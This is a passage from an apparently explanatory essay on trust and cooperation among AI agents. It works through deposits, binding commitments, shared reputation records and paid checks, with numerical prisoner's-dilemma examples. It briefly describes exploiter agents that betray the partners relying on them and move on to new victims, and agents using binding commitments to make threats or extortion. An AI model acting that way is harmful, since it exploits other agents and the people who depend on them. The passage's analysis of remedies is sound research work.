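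A deposit can help even when it doesn't cover the whole loss. Suppose the partner deposits 5 points, which the agent receives if the partner betrays it. The agent's possible loss falls from 9 to 4, and its threshold rises from 0.25 to 3/7, or about 0.43. At 0.409, relying on the partner is now just worthwhile, so the Bayesian and the agent anchored at 0.1 both make the right choice. If the deposit is larger than an exploiter's gain from betrayal, the exploiter has no reason to betray.

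However, an agent that can make binding promises can also make binding threats. Hammond and colleagues list extortion and mistaken commitments among the risks, and limits on agents' power to commit among the possible remedies. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that commitments that need everyone's consent, such as contracts, may favour cooperation more than commitments one side can make alone.

Rigid commitments can also turn accidents into lasting conflict. Suppose two honest agents each commit to defecting forever once the other defects, and accidents reverse one move in ten, as in Tirapongprasert and colleagues' games. Their chance of getting through ten rounds without an accident is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

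Shared records help with partners who move from one victim to the next. If an exploiter meets ten agents who each start at 0.2 and don't know what happened to the others, all ten rely on it and lose 90 points in total. If the first victim can warn the rest, the total loss is 9. However, the record has to identify the partner correctly, and agents need protection against false reports. The record also shows only how the partner behaved while its reputation was worth protecting.

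Public predictions don't remove the incentive to defect either. Kakade and Foster's *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium* shows that when all players act on the same weakly calibrated public forecast, play approaches a mixture of Nash equilibria. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection.

Deciding whether to check a partner before relying on it still requires a belief, but a rough one is often good enough. If the agent can give up 1 point to find out whether the partner will betray it, checking earns an expected 3 × (1 − p) − 1 points, where p is the probability of betrayal. This is better than relying blindly when p is above 0.11 and better than declining when p is below 0.67, so agents at 0.409 and 0.6 would both check. In the example with two kept promises and a broken one, checking earns 0.77 points on average. The agent anchored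 at 0.1 is just below the 0.11 threshold, so it skips the check and still relies on the partner.
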